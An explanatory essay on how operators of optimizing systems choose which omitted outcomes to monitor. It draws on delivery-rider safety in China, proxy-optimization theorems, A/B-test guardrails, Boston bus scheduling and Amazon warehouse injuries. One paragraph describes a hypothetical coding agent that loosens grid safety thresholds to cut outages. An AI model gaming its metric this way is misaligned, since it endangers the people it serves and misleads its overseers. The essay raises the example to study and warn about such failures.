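# Choosing which unoptimized outcomes to monitor after deploying an optimizing system

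## What an optimizing system leaves out of its objective

An optimizing system is software that searches among possible actions for those that raise or lower some number. Delivery companies use them to plan routes, lenders to decide who gets a loan, retailers to set prices, and online platforms to choose what each user sees. That number covers only part of what people care about. Software that cuts the minutes spent on each delivery also changes how riders behave in traffic, and a video feed that lifts watch time also changes what its viewers see. Nobody can measure all these effects, so people have to choose which ones to monitor after launch.

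*How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) describes how food delivery worked in China, where two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, then controlled almost 98 percent of the market. Algorithms assigned orders to riders on electric bikes and scooters and set the time allowed for each trip. The companies competed on low fees and speed, deadlines tightened, and riders who ran late paid heavy fines. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu published an investigation based on dozens of interviews. Riders said that they sped and ran red lights to meet the deadlines, and that the recommended routes often sent them against traffic or through walls.

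Meituan answered within a day by adding eight minutes of "flexible time". A year later, after regulators had asked for looser deadlines, it explained how it sets them. Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021) reports that four algorithms each estimate a delivery time and the rider gets the longest. The inputs include order details, local supply and demand, traffic, geography, distance and the usual length of each step, but not counts of crashes or injuries. Caixin doubted that longer deadlines would address the unsafe routes.

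Route planners elsewhere have a milder version of the same gap. Most classical methods minimize time, distance or cost, according to *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023), while expert drivers also look for good parking and avoid narrow streets. *Optimizing delivery for quick commerce factoring qualitative assessment of generated routes* (2025) drew up its checks using a survey of twenty delivery riders around Bengaluru, who reported routes that crossed railway lines and went through pedestrian areas.

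### Terms and tracking statuses

The *operator* is the organisation that runs a deployed optimizing system and decides what to measure about it. The *objective* is the quantity the operator builds or tunes the system to increase or reduce. An *unoptimized outcome* is an effect of the system that people care about but the objective omits, such as injuries to riders. The *monitoring set* consists of the unoptimized outcomes that the operator measures regularly after deployment. An *untracked outcome* is an unoptimized outcome that is outside this set, or that the operator measures only as an average that hides the harm.

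When a harm comes to light, it helps to ask what the operator was already doing about that outcome. This is the outcome's *tracking status*, which has five possible values.

| Tracking status | What it would mean for riders' injuries |
|---|---|
| Not measured | The operator keeps no count of crashes or injuries. |
| Measured only as an average | It has one national injury rate, in which a dangerous city disappears. |
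| Measured and not acted on | It sees injuries climb and leaves deadlines and routes alone. |
| Measured and acted on | It sees injuries climb and changes deadlines or routes. |
| Not known | The public record does not settle which description fits. |

An operator that counted injuries and did nothing had chosen the right outcome to monitor, and monitoring more outcomes would not have helped it. For Meituan and Ele.me the status is "not known" because neither account establishes whether anyone there was counting crashes before September 2020, though both make clear that the platforms penalized lateness.

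### Why omitted outcomes can get worse

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the designer of an AI system to someone drafting a contract, who also has to turn broad goals into terms that another party can carry out. Those terms always leave out something that matters, so the gaps are rarely due to carelessness alone. Omitting an outcome from the objective might not change that outcome, so any harm needs a further cause.

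An outcome left out of the objective often gets worse because it shares a resource with the one being optimized. A delivery rider can spend a minute waiting at a red light or getting closer to the next customer. Van drivers face a milder trade-off between convenience and cost. In 2021, Amazon and MIT ran a competition to predict the routes that experienced drivers would find convenient, efficient and safe. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024), which uses the competition's data, points out that these routes need not be the cheapest. A planner that optimizes only cost will therefore give up the driver's convenience wherever that saves money.

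The objective can also be a poor proxy for something harder to measure. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and scores better when there are fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

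People also adapt to the system. Delivery software set riders' deadlines and affected their pay, and riders ran red lights even though the software did not instruct them to. Wang Haisu, a Shanghai traffic policeman, makes this connection in *Ease the 'Electronic Whip' on Couriers* (Li, 2025). Li reports that violations and accidents have declined since Ele.me revised its algorithms after an agreement with couriers' representatives in April 2025, but gives no figures. A rider told the state newspaper China Daily that he used to carry up to 12 orders at a time and now carries six or seven. This is thin evidence of how much conditions improved, but it suggests that riders' conduct followed the deadlines, which a test of the routing software without riders could not have revealed.

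### A model of the trade-off

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a mathematical model of competition for resources. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute that people care about. Utility, U(s), measures how good the state is overall and rises strictly with every attribute. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the constraint function C also rises strictly with every attribute, so each improvement uses up some of a common resource. Each attribute i has a minimum value, bᵢ.

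The designer gives the system an objective, called a *proxy utility*, that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L) and strictly increases with each of those J. The system then moves the world through feasible states to maximize the proxy utility.

By Theorem 1, if the process converges to some state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its floor there. The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute k were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would leave the objective unchanged but reduce C, which would free some of the resource. That resource could then be used to raise an attribute j that the objective includes. The new state would be feasible and score higher, so the process could not have converged to the old one. This holds even if the system has no representation of k.

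Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are finite, so the model caps the sum of the four attributes' squares at 100. The designers put revenue and engagement quality into the objective. For illustration, suppose that the objective is the sum of those two, that every attribute has a floor of zero, and that the recommender starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), in the order listed. In each state below, the squares total 100, apart from rounding.

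| State | Objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimization helps at first, because a small cut in diversity frees enough of the budget to raise revenue by about seven times as much. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the exchange is one for one, and utility is as high as the constraint allows. After that, each added unit of revenue requires giving up more than a unit of something else. By (7, 7, 1, 1) the whole gain in utility is gone, and raising the objective by the last 0.14 points lowers utility by almost 2 more. An operator who watched only revenue and engagement quality would see both rise throughout and could not tell from them when the system began to do damage.

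In this example, revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. An attribute left out of the objective because it is hard to measure is likely to be left out of the monitoring set for the same reason.

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of utility u, however low, the set of states that are feasible, ignoring the floors, and at least as good as u must be *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. Bounded means that any state far enough out in any direction is either infeasible or worse than u. When the condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually takes utility down to u or below, whatever the choice of u. The converse also holds. The condition is usually met because of diminishing returns, which make trades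 that were worthwhile early on stop being worthwhile.

The recommender example shows only part of this. A sum of squares increases with an attribute only when that attribute is above zero, so pushing diversity below zero would free no resources. With floors at zero, the damage stops at 14.1, which is worse than the starting value, but the damage is far from unlimited.

### Where the model does not apply

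The floors matter a good deal. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, x and y, where utility is x + y, both floors are zero, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The objective is x alone. Full optimization from (3, 3) lowers utility from 6 to about 4.25, but from (2, 2) it raises utility from 4 to about 4.25, even though the compactness condition holds in both cases.

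The second start is better placed because it has slack. 2² + 2² is only 8, so x can grow to 4 while y stays at 2, for a utility of 6. After that, further growth in x reduces y, and the final quarter-point of x takes y to zero. A before-and-after comparison would show a net gain in utility but miss both its peak and the collapse of y. Such slack is probably common soon after a launch, which is one reason to distrust a finding of no harm from the first few months.

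The model assumes that every improvement uses up resource, so it cannot represent outcomes that improve together. For example, a crash makes a delivery late, so over some range, optimizing for speed could also reduce crashes and injuries. An operator can reasonably give such an outcome less attention than one that competes directly with the objective, but it should recheck the relation as the system gets stronger. As Neth notes, two quantities that moved together before anyone optimized can stop moving together under optimization pressure.

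Both theorems also concern optimization carried to its end, and say nothing about how fast that end arrives. Real systems often stop well short of it. In the recommender example, stopping anywhere before (7, 7, 1, 1) leaves people better off than at the start. Neth considers a policy of optimizing until things get worse and then stopping, and sees the difficulty: somebody has to notice that things are getting worse, effects may be delayed, and a decline may have some other cause. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates to the objective can also avoid the loss, under stronger assumptions.)

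### What later work changes

Neth's other objection is that compactness rules out any utility function with a lower limit, and proxies can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth's Actual Balance condition fits the operator's problem better. It holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Given Theorem 1, an optimization process that converges must then leave people worse off than they were. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It fails at (1, 1, 7, 7) because losing diversity alone could still leave a utility of 17.3 if the budget were split equally among the other three attributes. Yet optimization ends at 14.1 because diversity and well-being fall together. Checking the omitted outcomes one at a time can therefore miss a harm that comes from several of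 them declining at once.

An objective can include every attribute people care about and still lead to a bad outcome if it trades them off at the wrong rates. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study such objectives in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Their example is a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but can end up sacrificing satisfaction completely. They show that if the feasible states are bounded, and people place a low value on some state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, then some objective that includes every attribute leads to a result at least that bad. In the recommender example, if the objective includes all four attributes but weights revenue and engagement quality seven times as heavily as the other two, the system settles at (7, 7, 1, 1), where utility is no higher than at the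 start. At ten to one, utility ends lower, at about 15.5. Cross and colleagues prove that such objectives exist but don't estimate how likely a designer is to pick one. Still, an outcome with a small weight in the objective may need monitoring almost as much as one with no weight.

Another error is to reward a means as though it were the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates this with three states. An ordinary state has a reward of 0, a stepping stone has a reward of −1, and the goal beyond it has a large reward M, but after each visit to the goal the system must spend a long time back in the ordinary state. The best policy is to keep making the round trip. But if the objective credits the stepping stone with even a twentieth of M, and the wait is long enough, staying on the stepping stone forever scores higher than the round trip,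 although its true average reward is −1, the worst possible. Something similar could happen to an operator that rewards clicks because they used to lead to satisfied readers. The operator would need to measure satisfaction separately, because the click count would look excellent either way.

In a 2026 paper, the same three researchers derive a lower bound on how many bits of information about what people want a designer would have to specify to make a fixed objective safe for a very capable agent. The bound grows as the chance of attaining any particular outcome shrinks, because the designer cannot know in advance which good outcomes will be attainable and so has to plan for a great many of them. A designer can patch any single failure once somebody has found it, but there are too many possible failures to list beforehand. The proof makes the severe assumption that the value of one outcome,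 or of one cluster of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the value of the next. It also concerns agents far more capable than a route planner. The argument about lists still applies reasonably well to monitoring, because somebody also has to list the outcomes to monitor beforehand.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information an objective is allowed to carry, some objective within that limit, optimized to some limited degree, improves on the starting point. This holds provided that the best policies available without any information differ in how well they actually perform. In practice, developers limit optimization by stopping training early or by penalizing departures from a baseline policy. The theorem does not show how to calculate a suitable degree of optimization, so an operator would have to find it by monitoring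 the outcomes that the objective leaves out.

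## How operators choose monitoring metrics now

Companies that run *A/B tests* have published the most about how they choose what to monitor. In these tests, one random group of users gets a product change, another keeps the current version, and the company compares the two. The team behind the change picks a success metric that it hopes to improve and *guardrail metrics* that must not get worse by more than a stated amount. Guardrail metrics come closest to a monitoring set, but teams use them mostly to judge proposed changes and less to watch what is already running.

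### Guardrails in product experiments

Spotify requires teams to monitor certain guardrail metrics in addition to any they choose themselves. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, describes two required kinds. Global guardrails, such as app stability and core engagement, apply to every experiment in the company. Local guardrails apply to one *surface*, Spotify's term for a part of the product such as the mobile home screen. Once someone marks a metric as required, the testing software checks it in every experiment on that surface. According to Spotify's *Surface Settings*, the software can also end an experiment automatically when such a metric gets significantly worse. Some automation is probably unavoidable, since Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports that more than 58 teams ran 520 experiments on the home screen in one year.

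Spotify's *Metrics*, a guide for experimenters, gives two reasons to add a guardrail: to protect performance or product quality, and to protect a metric that another part of the organisation cares about. The common examples in Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* are start-up time, crash rates, use of other parts of the product, revenue, support contacts and uninstalls. All of them concern current users or the company's income. Schultzberg, in *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, imagines an online grocery that adds an express checkout with a short list of personalized items. The success metric is the share of successful checkouts, and the guardrail is the average purchase amount, which protects the shop's sales. The shop would need another metric to find out whether hurried customers bought food they later threw away.

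Rydberg wants teams to choose guardrails before a test, because a team that has already seen the results can explain away any decline. Rydberg also recommends guardrails for particular user segments and for longer periods, since a change can help the average user while harming a segment, or look good for a few weeks and then fade. Spotify therefore knows about both problems. (The 42 percent in Rydberg's title includes changes that merely failed to help.) Spotify sells its testing software to other companies, so it has a reason to present the system favourably. Its published examples also may not match its full internal list.

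Airbnb built its system around conflicts between teams. One team may work on fraud and another on customer satisfaction, and a change that improves one team's metrics can damage the other's. InfoQ's *Airbnb*, which summarizes an article by the Airbnb data scientist Tatiana Xifara, reports that a change failing any of three statistical checks goes to the affected teams and stakeholders for review, about 25 times a month. This gives a metric someone inside the company to defend it, which suggests that an outcome no team owns has nobody to receive the escalation, though InfoQ does not discuss that case.

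*STEDII Properties of a Good Metric* (2022), published by Microsoft's experimentation group at Microsoft Research, lists six properties for judging individual metrics: sensitivity, trustworthiness, efficiency, debuggability (how easily engineers can find out why a metric moved), interpretability and actionability, and inclusivity and fairness. The efficiency requirement rules out many metrics. The proportion of monthly active users is a common business measure, but a test would have to run for months to compute it, so the group prefers days active per user. The group also advises against measures that need a laboratory or user interviews, and warns that human judges are expensive. A survey after every change would annoy users, and many would not answer.

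These rules are sensible for a company that has run hundreds of thousands of tests, but a measure of community well-being would probably fail them because it is too slow and expensive to collect. Broad measures do better on sensitivity. Sessions per user, for instance, rarely rises quickly in a mature product but falls easily, so it is a poor success metric but a good guardrail.

On fairness, Microsoft Research acknowledges that an average can hide harm to a segment. Missing data can hide it too. People with slow connections may give up before the page has loaded enough to send any data, so the metric leaves out the people the change hurt most. Microsoft Research suggests breaking results down by segments such as new users or owners of cheap devices. Ideally, a segmentation has fewer than 20 groups, each large enough for a reliable test, so analysts would use world regions instead of 180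 or more countries.

That preference for large segments works against small groups. The smallest relative change that a test has an 80 percent chance of detecting is roughly 4 × CV / √n, where n is the number of users in each arm of the test and CV is the metric's standard deviation divided by its mean. (Microsoft's post omits the square root.) If CV is 2 and each arm has a million users, the test can detect a change of 0.8 percent. For a group that makes up one percent of users, the change must reach 8 percent before the test is equally likely to detect it.

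Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, uses similar practices in experiments run by AI agents. *AgentX* (2026) reports a three-week deployment in which agents turned 374 ideas into 10 launchable changes. Each business domain, such as live streaming or advertising, sets its own guardrails, and only a small set of stability metrics applies across domains. The agents also combine several business objectives into one weighted score, so a decline in one guardrail does not always block a change. Severe declines do, but moderate ones go to human reviewers, who can approve the change if the gain is large enough. An outcome with a small weight could therefore fall a long way with little effect on the score, the same weakness that Cross and colleagues found in weighted objectives.

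### What machine learning teams track

A deployed model can start making worse decisions even when no one has launched a change, so teams also need routine monitoring. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Participants mapped their system onto a poster, then explained how past incidents surfaced and how they found the causes. The researchers asked open questions instead of offering a list of possible measures, and coded the transcripts for what each team systematically recorded.

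| What teams measured | Example | Sessions, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| The model's predictions | Share of cases predicted positive | 6 |
| Data reaching the model when it predicts | Rate of missing values | 5 |
| Actions taken on the predictions | Intervention rate | 4 |
| Observed outcomes | Conversion rate | 4 |

Predictions are a convenient general alarm because they are available immediately and a fault almost anywhere upstream tends to disturb them. Outcomes come further down the list, and the four sessions that tracked them mostly tracked business results such as conversion rates, customer satisfaction and prevented losses, so probably fewer than four measured something their objective left out.

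Practitioners wanted more outcome data, but results arrived late. Effects were also small, and so much else changed at the same time that a team could not attribute a shift in sales to a new model. One team wanted customer feedback, but its product had no way to collect it. Teams at an earlier stage preferred to build models and track their performance. When experiments were expensive and effects small, these teams chose what Leest and colleagues call "velocity over validation infrastructure".

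Sometimes the system's actions hide the outcome. If a hospital intervenes early with patients whom a model flags, it cannot see which of them would otherwise have been readmitted. Teams in two sessions dealt with this by keeping a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group whose predictions they record but do not act on. In two other sessions, regulation or business risk ruled that out. An operator may have good reasons for not keeping a holdout, especially in medicine, but it then needs other evidence of the system's effects.

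Much of the remaining monitoring is informal. One participant called colleagues the team's monitoring tool because they report any output that looks wrong. In five sessions, at least some knowledge of what counts as correct was not written down. Alert colleagues can notice a harm that nobody listed if it shows up in something they see at work, but a rider's injury probably would not show up there.

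The study is limited evidence about neglected outcomes because the researchers relied on what participants told them and did not inspect dashboards or alert settings. They also asked about monitoring incidents and faults, so a participant's silence about workers or bystanders does not show that the organisation ignored them.

### Uncertainty about what to monitor

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has gathered a wider range of views in its report AI 800-4. For Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, the evidence came from three workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 200 participants, and from 87 papers. They sorted it into six categories of monitoring:

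- Functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended.
- Operational: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure.
- Human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and its outputs are of high quality.
- Security: whether it is open to attack or misuse.
- Compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and other rules.
- Large-scale impacts: whether it promotes "human flourishing".

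Most unoptimized outcomes, as defined here, fall under large-scale impacts, and some fall under human factors or compliance. The categories could help an operator notice that it has, say, forty operational metrics and none for large-scale impacts, but they do not help it choose between measuring riders' injuries and their sleep. One workshop participant said that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Others asked whether existing metrics are sufficient, and whether monitoring should depend on the level of risk or on the particular use.

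Participants also named two traps. The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where data are easy to get. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. An operator can fall into both if it measures harm by support contacts because it already counts them, then rewards managers for reducing the count.

Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure how often organisations choose metrics badly. Their report concentrates on generative AI, though they consider the concepts relevant to other kinds of machine learning, and it leaves out measures of society at large. It is good evidence that experienced people lack an agreed method for choosing metrics, but much weaker evidence about what a particular lender or delivery company does.

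### Which outcomes these habits favour and miss

Operators most readily adopt a metric that changes during a test, takes little computation and describes current users. They are also more likely to adopt it if some team will object when it declines. The table lists outcomes that lack one or more of these advantages, and separates the gaps stated in the sources from those that are only inferred.

| Outcome | Why operators tend to miss it | Stated or inferred |
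|---|---|---|
| Delayed effects | The test ends too soon, or results arrive too late to use | Stated by Microsoft Research, Leest and colleagues and Rao and colleagues |
| Users who give up early | They send little or no data | Stated by Microsoft Research |
| Harm spread thinly over many people | It may be invisible in any one person's case | Stated by Rao and colleagues |
| Harm to small groups | Averages hide it, and analysts prefer large segments | Microsoft Research states the problem with averages; the effect of preferring large segments is inferred |
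| Rejected applicants | The operator never sees how they would have fared | Inferred from the hidden outcomes that Leest and colleagues describe |
| Workers | Tests usually compare groups of users | Inferred |
| Bystanders | They have no account and generate no usage data | Inferred |

A delivery app illustrates the last two gaps. Suppose it promises faster delivery to a random half of its customers. The same riders carry orders for both halves, so if they start to ride more dangerously, the extra crashes will not show up as a difference between the two groups. Riders may also hit pedestrians who are not customers. The company could collect crash reports from riders or insurers, and the published accounts do not rule out that some operators do this. But it would have to do so deliberately, because ordinary testing would not produce these reports.

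A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but it cannot observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. It can count rejections by group from its own records if it knows or can estimate each applicant's group. It is harder for the lender to learn how rejection affected applicants' lives, because it often has no further contact with them.

Guardrails can also miss a harm that was there from the start. They compare a change with the current version, so if the current version already encourages compulsive use, users in both groups suffer and the comparison may show no difference. Rydberg also warns that losses as small as 0.2 percent in a metric nobody watches add up over many launches. Spotify's software lets a company exclude the same randomly chosen users from a whole set of experiments for a period, which can reveal the accumulated effect if someone has chosen the right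 metric to compute.

### Why operators keep the list short

Operators have real reasons for not measuring everything, and the most concrete is probably the need for data. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) points out that each added guardrail is another condition a change must meet before launch. Suppose a harmless change has ten guardrails, and each test independently has an 80 percent chance of confirming that no serious decline occurred. The chance that all ten tests confirm this is about 11 percent. Raising it to 80 percent would require a chance of about 98 percent for each test, which takes more users or more time. *Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026) observes that people often give up on such strict tests because they cannot get a large enough sample.

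Spotify's required guardrails avoid the extra sample by looking only for signs of decline. Finding none gives weaker assurance than showing that any decline is small. The company also classes a neutral experiment as "no learning" if it lacks enough data on even one metric. Teams may respond to this demanding standard by leaving out metrics that are slow to measure, although Spotify does not report this happening.

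More measures also produce more false alarms. Teams in two of the focus groups found that broad monitoring flagged many inconsequential changes, which made the serious ones harder to find. One team now acts only when several signals shift together, which reduces false alarms but risks missing a harm that shows in a single measure. Rydberg similarly holds that a guardrail is too sensitive if it fires on every experiment and is measuring the wrong thing if it never fires. The second claim is doubtful for rare, severe harms, since a count of deaths may stay at zero for years and still be worth monitoring.

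Operators weigh stricter checks against speed. At Airbnb, more precise results require longer tests. Spotify recommends requiring reviewers only where mistakes would be serious, because reviews slow down launches. Schultzberg argues that demanding too much rigour from inexperienced teams delays their first experiments, but says most Spotify teams move to stricter guardrail tests within a year. Participants in the NIST workshops described competitive pressure to release quickly, even in fields where errors have serious consequences.

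Protecting privacy makes it harder to monitor harms, especially to small groups. To learn whether a system harms children or elderly people, an operator needs to know something about who its users are, but detailed records of a small group make its members easier to identify. Workshop participants wanted to learn about these harms without using identifying information. They also mentioned money, computing costs and the difficulty of hiring people who know what to look for.

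Most of these objections apply to checking every outcome in every experiment. They are weaker against measuring an outcome a few times a year, outside any launch decision. A quarterly survey of delivery riders would cost money and would need to keep their answers confidential from their managers, but it would not delay any launches.

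## Logistics: routes, warehouses and work schedules

Logistics operators often have the data that would reveal a harm. A draft timetable shows which families will have to rearrange their mornings, and a warehouse's scanners count every item a worker handles. The disputes in the cases below are mostly about whether anyone looked at those data closely enough and what the operator did next.

### School start times in Boston

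A school district can save money by having one bus serve several schools, but only if the schools start at different times. Boston launched a national competition in 2016 to find better bus routes and start times, and a team from MIT won. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* describes the team's algorithm, which assigns students to stops, combines the stops into routes, and assigns a bus to each route. In the summer of 2017, the algorithm allowed the district to cut its fleet by 7 percent.

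Choosing the start times was harder. As Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) explain in *From School Buses to Start Times*, a district has to estimate how each timetable would affect transport costs and balance those costs against competing aims. The cost of an 8 a.m. start at one school depends on when other schools start, because a bus must finish one run before it begins the next. The algorithm therefore estimated costs for pairs of schools at pairs of times and searched for a timetable with a low total cost. It was also designed to reduce the number of teenagers starting before 8 a.m., for the sake of their sleep and health, and the number of young children finishing after 4 p.m.

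In December 2017, Boston announced a timetable that would have changed the start time at more than 80 percent of its roughly 125 schools. Many elementary schools would have opened at 7:15 a.m. and closed at 1:15 p.m. Parents objected that they would have to pay for afternoon care or change their working hours. The district withdrew the plan within weeks but continued the routing work. Bertsimas later told K-12 Dive that parents find it hard to see the big picture when a change hurts their own children.

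That is probably true, but the parents had also noticed a gap in the objective. A penalty for late finishes does nothing to prevent very early ones, and the average start time can be good even when one family's day is severely disrupted. Since the timetable never took effect, this was a predicted harm. Its tracking status is "not known" because the public record does not show whether the district had counted the families who would struggle. The district could have used the draft timetable to count, by neighbourhood and family income, the children whose day would move by more than an hour and the young children who would finish before 2 p.m. Because the problem was missed, teenagers also lost the later starts that the plan would have given them.

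### Injuries in Amazon's warehouses

Amazon tracks how many items its warehouse workers handle per hour. Software ranks people who do the same job and automatically sends written warnings to the slowest 5 percent, according to *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report from the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. The committee's majority staff, working for Senator Bernie Sanders, spent 18 months investigating whether Amazon's pace of work injures people. They interviewed 135 workers and obtained 285 documents from the company, some describing internal studies.

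One of these studies, Project Soteria, set out to explain an unexpected drop in injuries early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the total injury rate fell 40 percent from its 2019 level. In March 2020 Amazon had stopped monitoring work rates, paused its speed-related warnings and allowed unlimited unpaid time off. The Soteria team analysed more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks, using 42 variables. In some facilities, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first speed-related warning. The team estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off reduced an average full-time employee's chance of a reported injury by 15 percent.

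Project Elderwand, which began around 2021, studied back injuries among *pickers*, who take items from shelves that robots bring to them. The team set an upper limit of 1,940 picks per ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks. Pickers averaged 2,398 picks per shift.

The teams proposed several changes that would have eased the pace or strain of the work. The table shows what happened to these proposals, according to the committee.

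| Proposal | Evidence behind it | What Amazon did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the pause in speed-related warnings | Injuries fell during the pause | Rejected it |
| Warn the slowest 3 percent instead of 5 | The link between warnings and injuries | Adopted it in October 2020, later returned to 5 percent |
| Test more flexible time off | Fewer reported injuries among workers with more of it | Apparently rejected it |
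| Move pickers to another job for at least a quarter of the shift | Half as many muscle and joint injuries in a pilot | Ran the pilot; the committee saw no evidence that it became permanent |
| Leave 10 to 15 seconds between robot-borne shelves | A correlation between pace and injuries | Dropped the planned pilot after another team's review |
| Limit pickers to 1,940 picks a shift | An estimated 19.1 percent lower risk of muscle and joint injuries | Ran a small trial, then dropped the limit |

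An August 2020 Soteria document records that Amazon's leaders wanted recommendations that would reduce injuries without hurting productivity or on-time delivery. The team then calculated that pickers could go from 282 to 341 items an hour with no rise in injuries, but only if Amazon also made changes such as staffing fully and increasing unpaid time off by more than 600 percent. The committee saw no evidence that Amazon adopted this plan.

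The estimate for Elderwand's limit may be unreliable. The limit lowers picks from 2,398 to 1,940, which is itself a cut of 19.1 percent, so the team may have assumed that risk falls in proportion to picks. The team also estimated that each additional 100 items raises injury risk by 0.7 to 0.9 percent. At that rate, the limit would lower the risk by only 3 or 4 percent.

In 2022 Amazon asked a team called Core AI to re-examine Soteria's work. Core AI reached the opposite conclusion, that faster workers had lower injury rates. People averaging 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of people averaging 100. The team suggested that some workers were both slower and more prone to injury, which it called "frailty". The team acknowledged two limits of its analysis. It could not follow individuals over time, so a worker who slowed down because of a sore shoulder and reported it later would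 make slow work look dangerous. It also had no data on the rates workers were expected to reach, so it could not test whether people hurt themselves rushing to meet a high target.

Soteria has weaknesses too. Many things besides the warnings changed in March 2020, and a Core AI economist testified that the study had not controlled for confounding factors. Flexible time off might also reduce injury reports if people with minor pain recover at home. The committee did not have the underlying data for either analysis and could not settle the disagreement.

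Amazon replied that the Soteria study was inaccurate and that the company had never used it. It pointed out that its US rate of recordable injuries, those needing more than basic first aid, fell by 28 percent from 2019 to 2023, and the rate of injuries that kept a worker off the job for at least a day fell by 75 percent. Deliveries got faster over the same period, which Amazon attributes to storing products closer to customers. This is good evidence that deliveries can get faster without raising injury rates. It is weaker evidence about picking, because delivery time doesn't measure how many items a picker handles in an hour, and because a company-wide rate can fall while one job remains dangerous.

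The two sides also disagree about how to compare Amazon with other companies. The committee calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30 percent more injuries than the industry average in 2023. Amazon prefers to compare its large warehouses with employers of more than 1,000 people, because the buildings in that comparison average 1,400 employees.

Amazon also says the Elderwand trial showed that the intervention was ineffective. The trial used software that was supposed to make pickers take a break when they worked too fast, but an Amazon witness testified that the software could not enforce the limit. The Elderwand team had already warned that the sample was too small to show an effect on injuries. The trial therefore showed that the software did not work, but it did not show whether picking fewer items would protect workers' backs.

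Amazon has won the legal rulings so far in Washington state. The Washington State Department of Labor and Industries classed a violation at Amazon's Kent fulfillment center as wilful because it had already cited three other Amazon sites for similar hazards (*Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center*). In July 2024 a judge found too little evidence that the pace of work was hazardous, according to Amazon's statement in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Says Washington State Injury Case Has Been Dismissed* (2024). That October an appeals board upheld the decision to drop all four citations (Bend Bulletin, *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial*, 2024). The regulator planned to go to the superior court. These rulings should carry considerable weight, since the judge heard six weeks of testimony that included criticism of Soteria.

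The dispute has since moved to New York, where the state labour department began investigating the JFK8 warehouse on Staten Island in early November 2026. The Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* describes the union campaign that the foundations supported and that led to the investigation. The department has not yet established whether Amazon broke the law.

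The link between pace and injuries best fits the tracking status "measured and not acted on", though Amazon denies the link. The company did act on injuries in other ways, such as adjustable workstations and software that directs workers to shelves between shoulder and mid-thigh height. A better early measure would have been the injury rate at each target speed and number of picks per shift, tracked for the same workers over time to show whether the injury or the slowdown came first. Amazon was already counting picks, but the Soteria team described its 2020 study as the company's first comprehensive causal analysis of injuries.

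### Amazon's fast-delivery areas

*Amazon Doesn't Consider the Race of Its Customers. Should It?* (2016), by the Bloomberg reporters Ingold and Soper, compared Amazon's same-day delivery areas with census data. In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in an area with the service. In Boston, Amazon did not serve Roxbury, a mostly black neighbourhood, but served the neighbourhoods around it.

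Amazon answered that race played no part and that it had considered how many members of Prime, its paid subscription, lived in an area, how far away the nearest warehouse was, and whether a carrier could deliver in the evening. These are ordinary commercial criteria, but in a segregated city they can exclude black neighbourhoods even if nobody considers race. Poor service may also discourage people from joining Prime, which would keep the area unattractive to Amazon. After the criticism, Amazon extended the service to Roxbury and to excluded parts of New York and Chicago.

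The tracking status is "not known" because Amazon described what went into its decisions but did not say whether anyone had checked the resulting map. The share of a city's population with same-day delivery would not have shown the gap, but breaking that share down by neighbourhood and comparing it with public census figures would have revealed it before launch.

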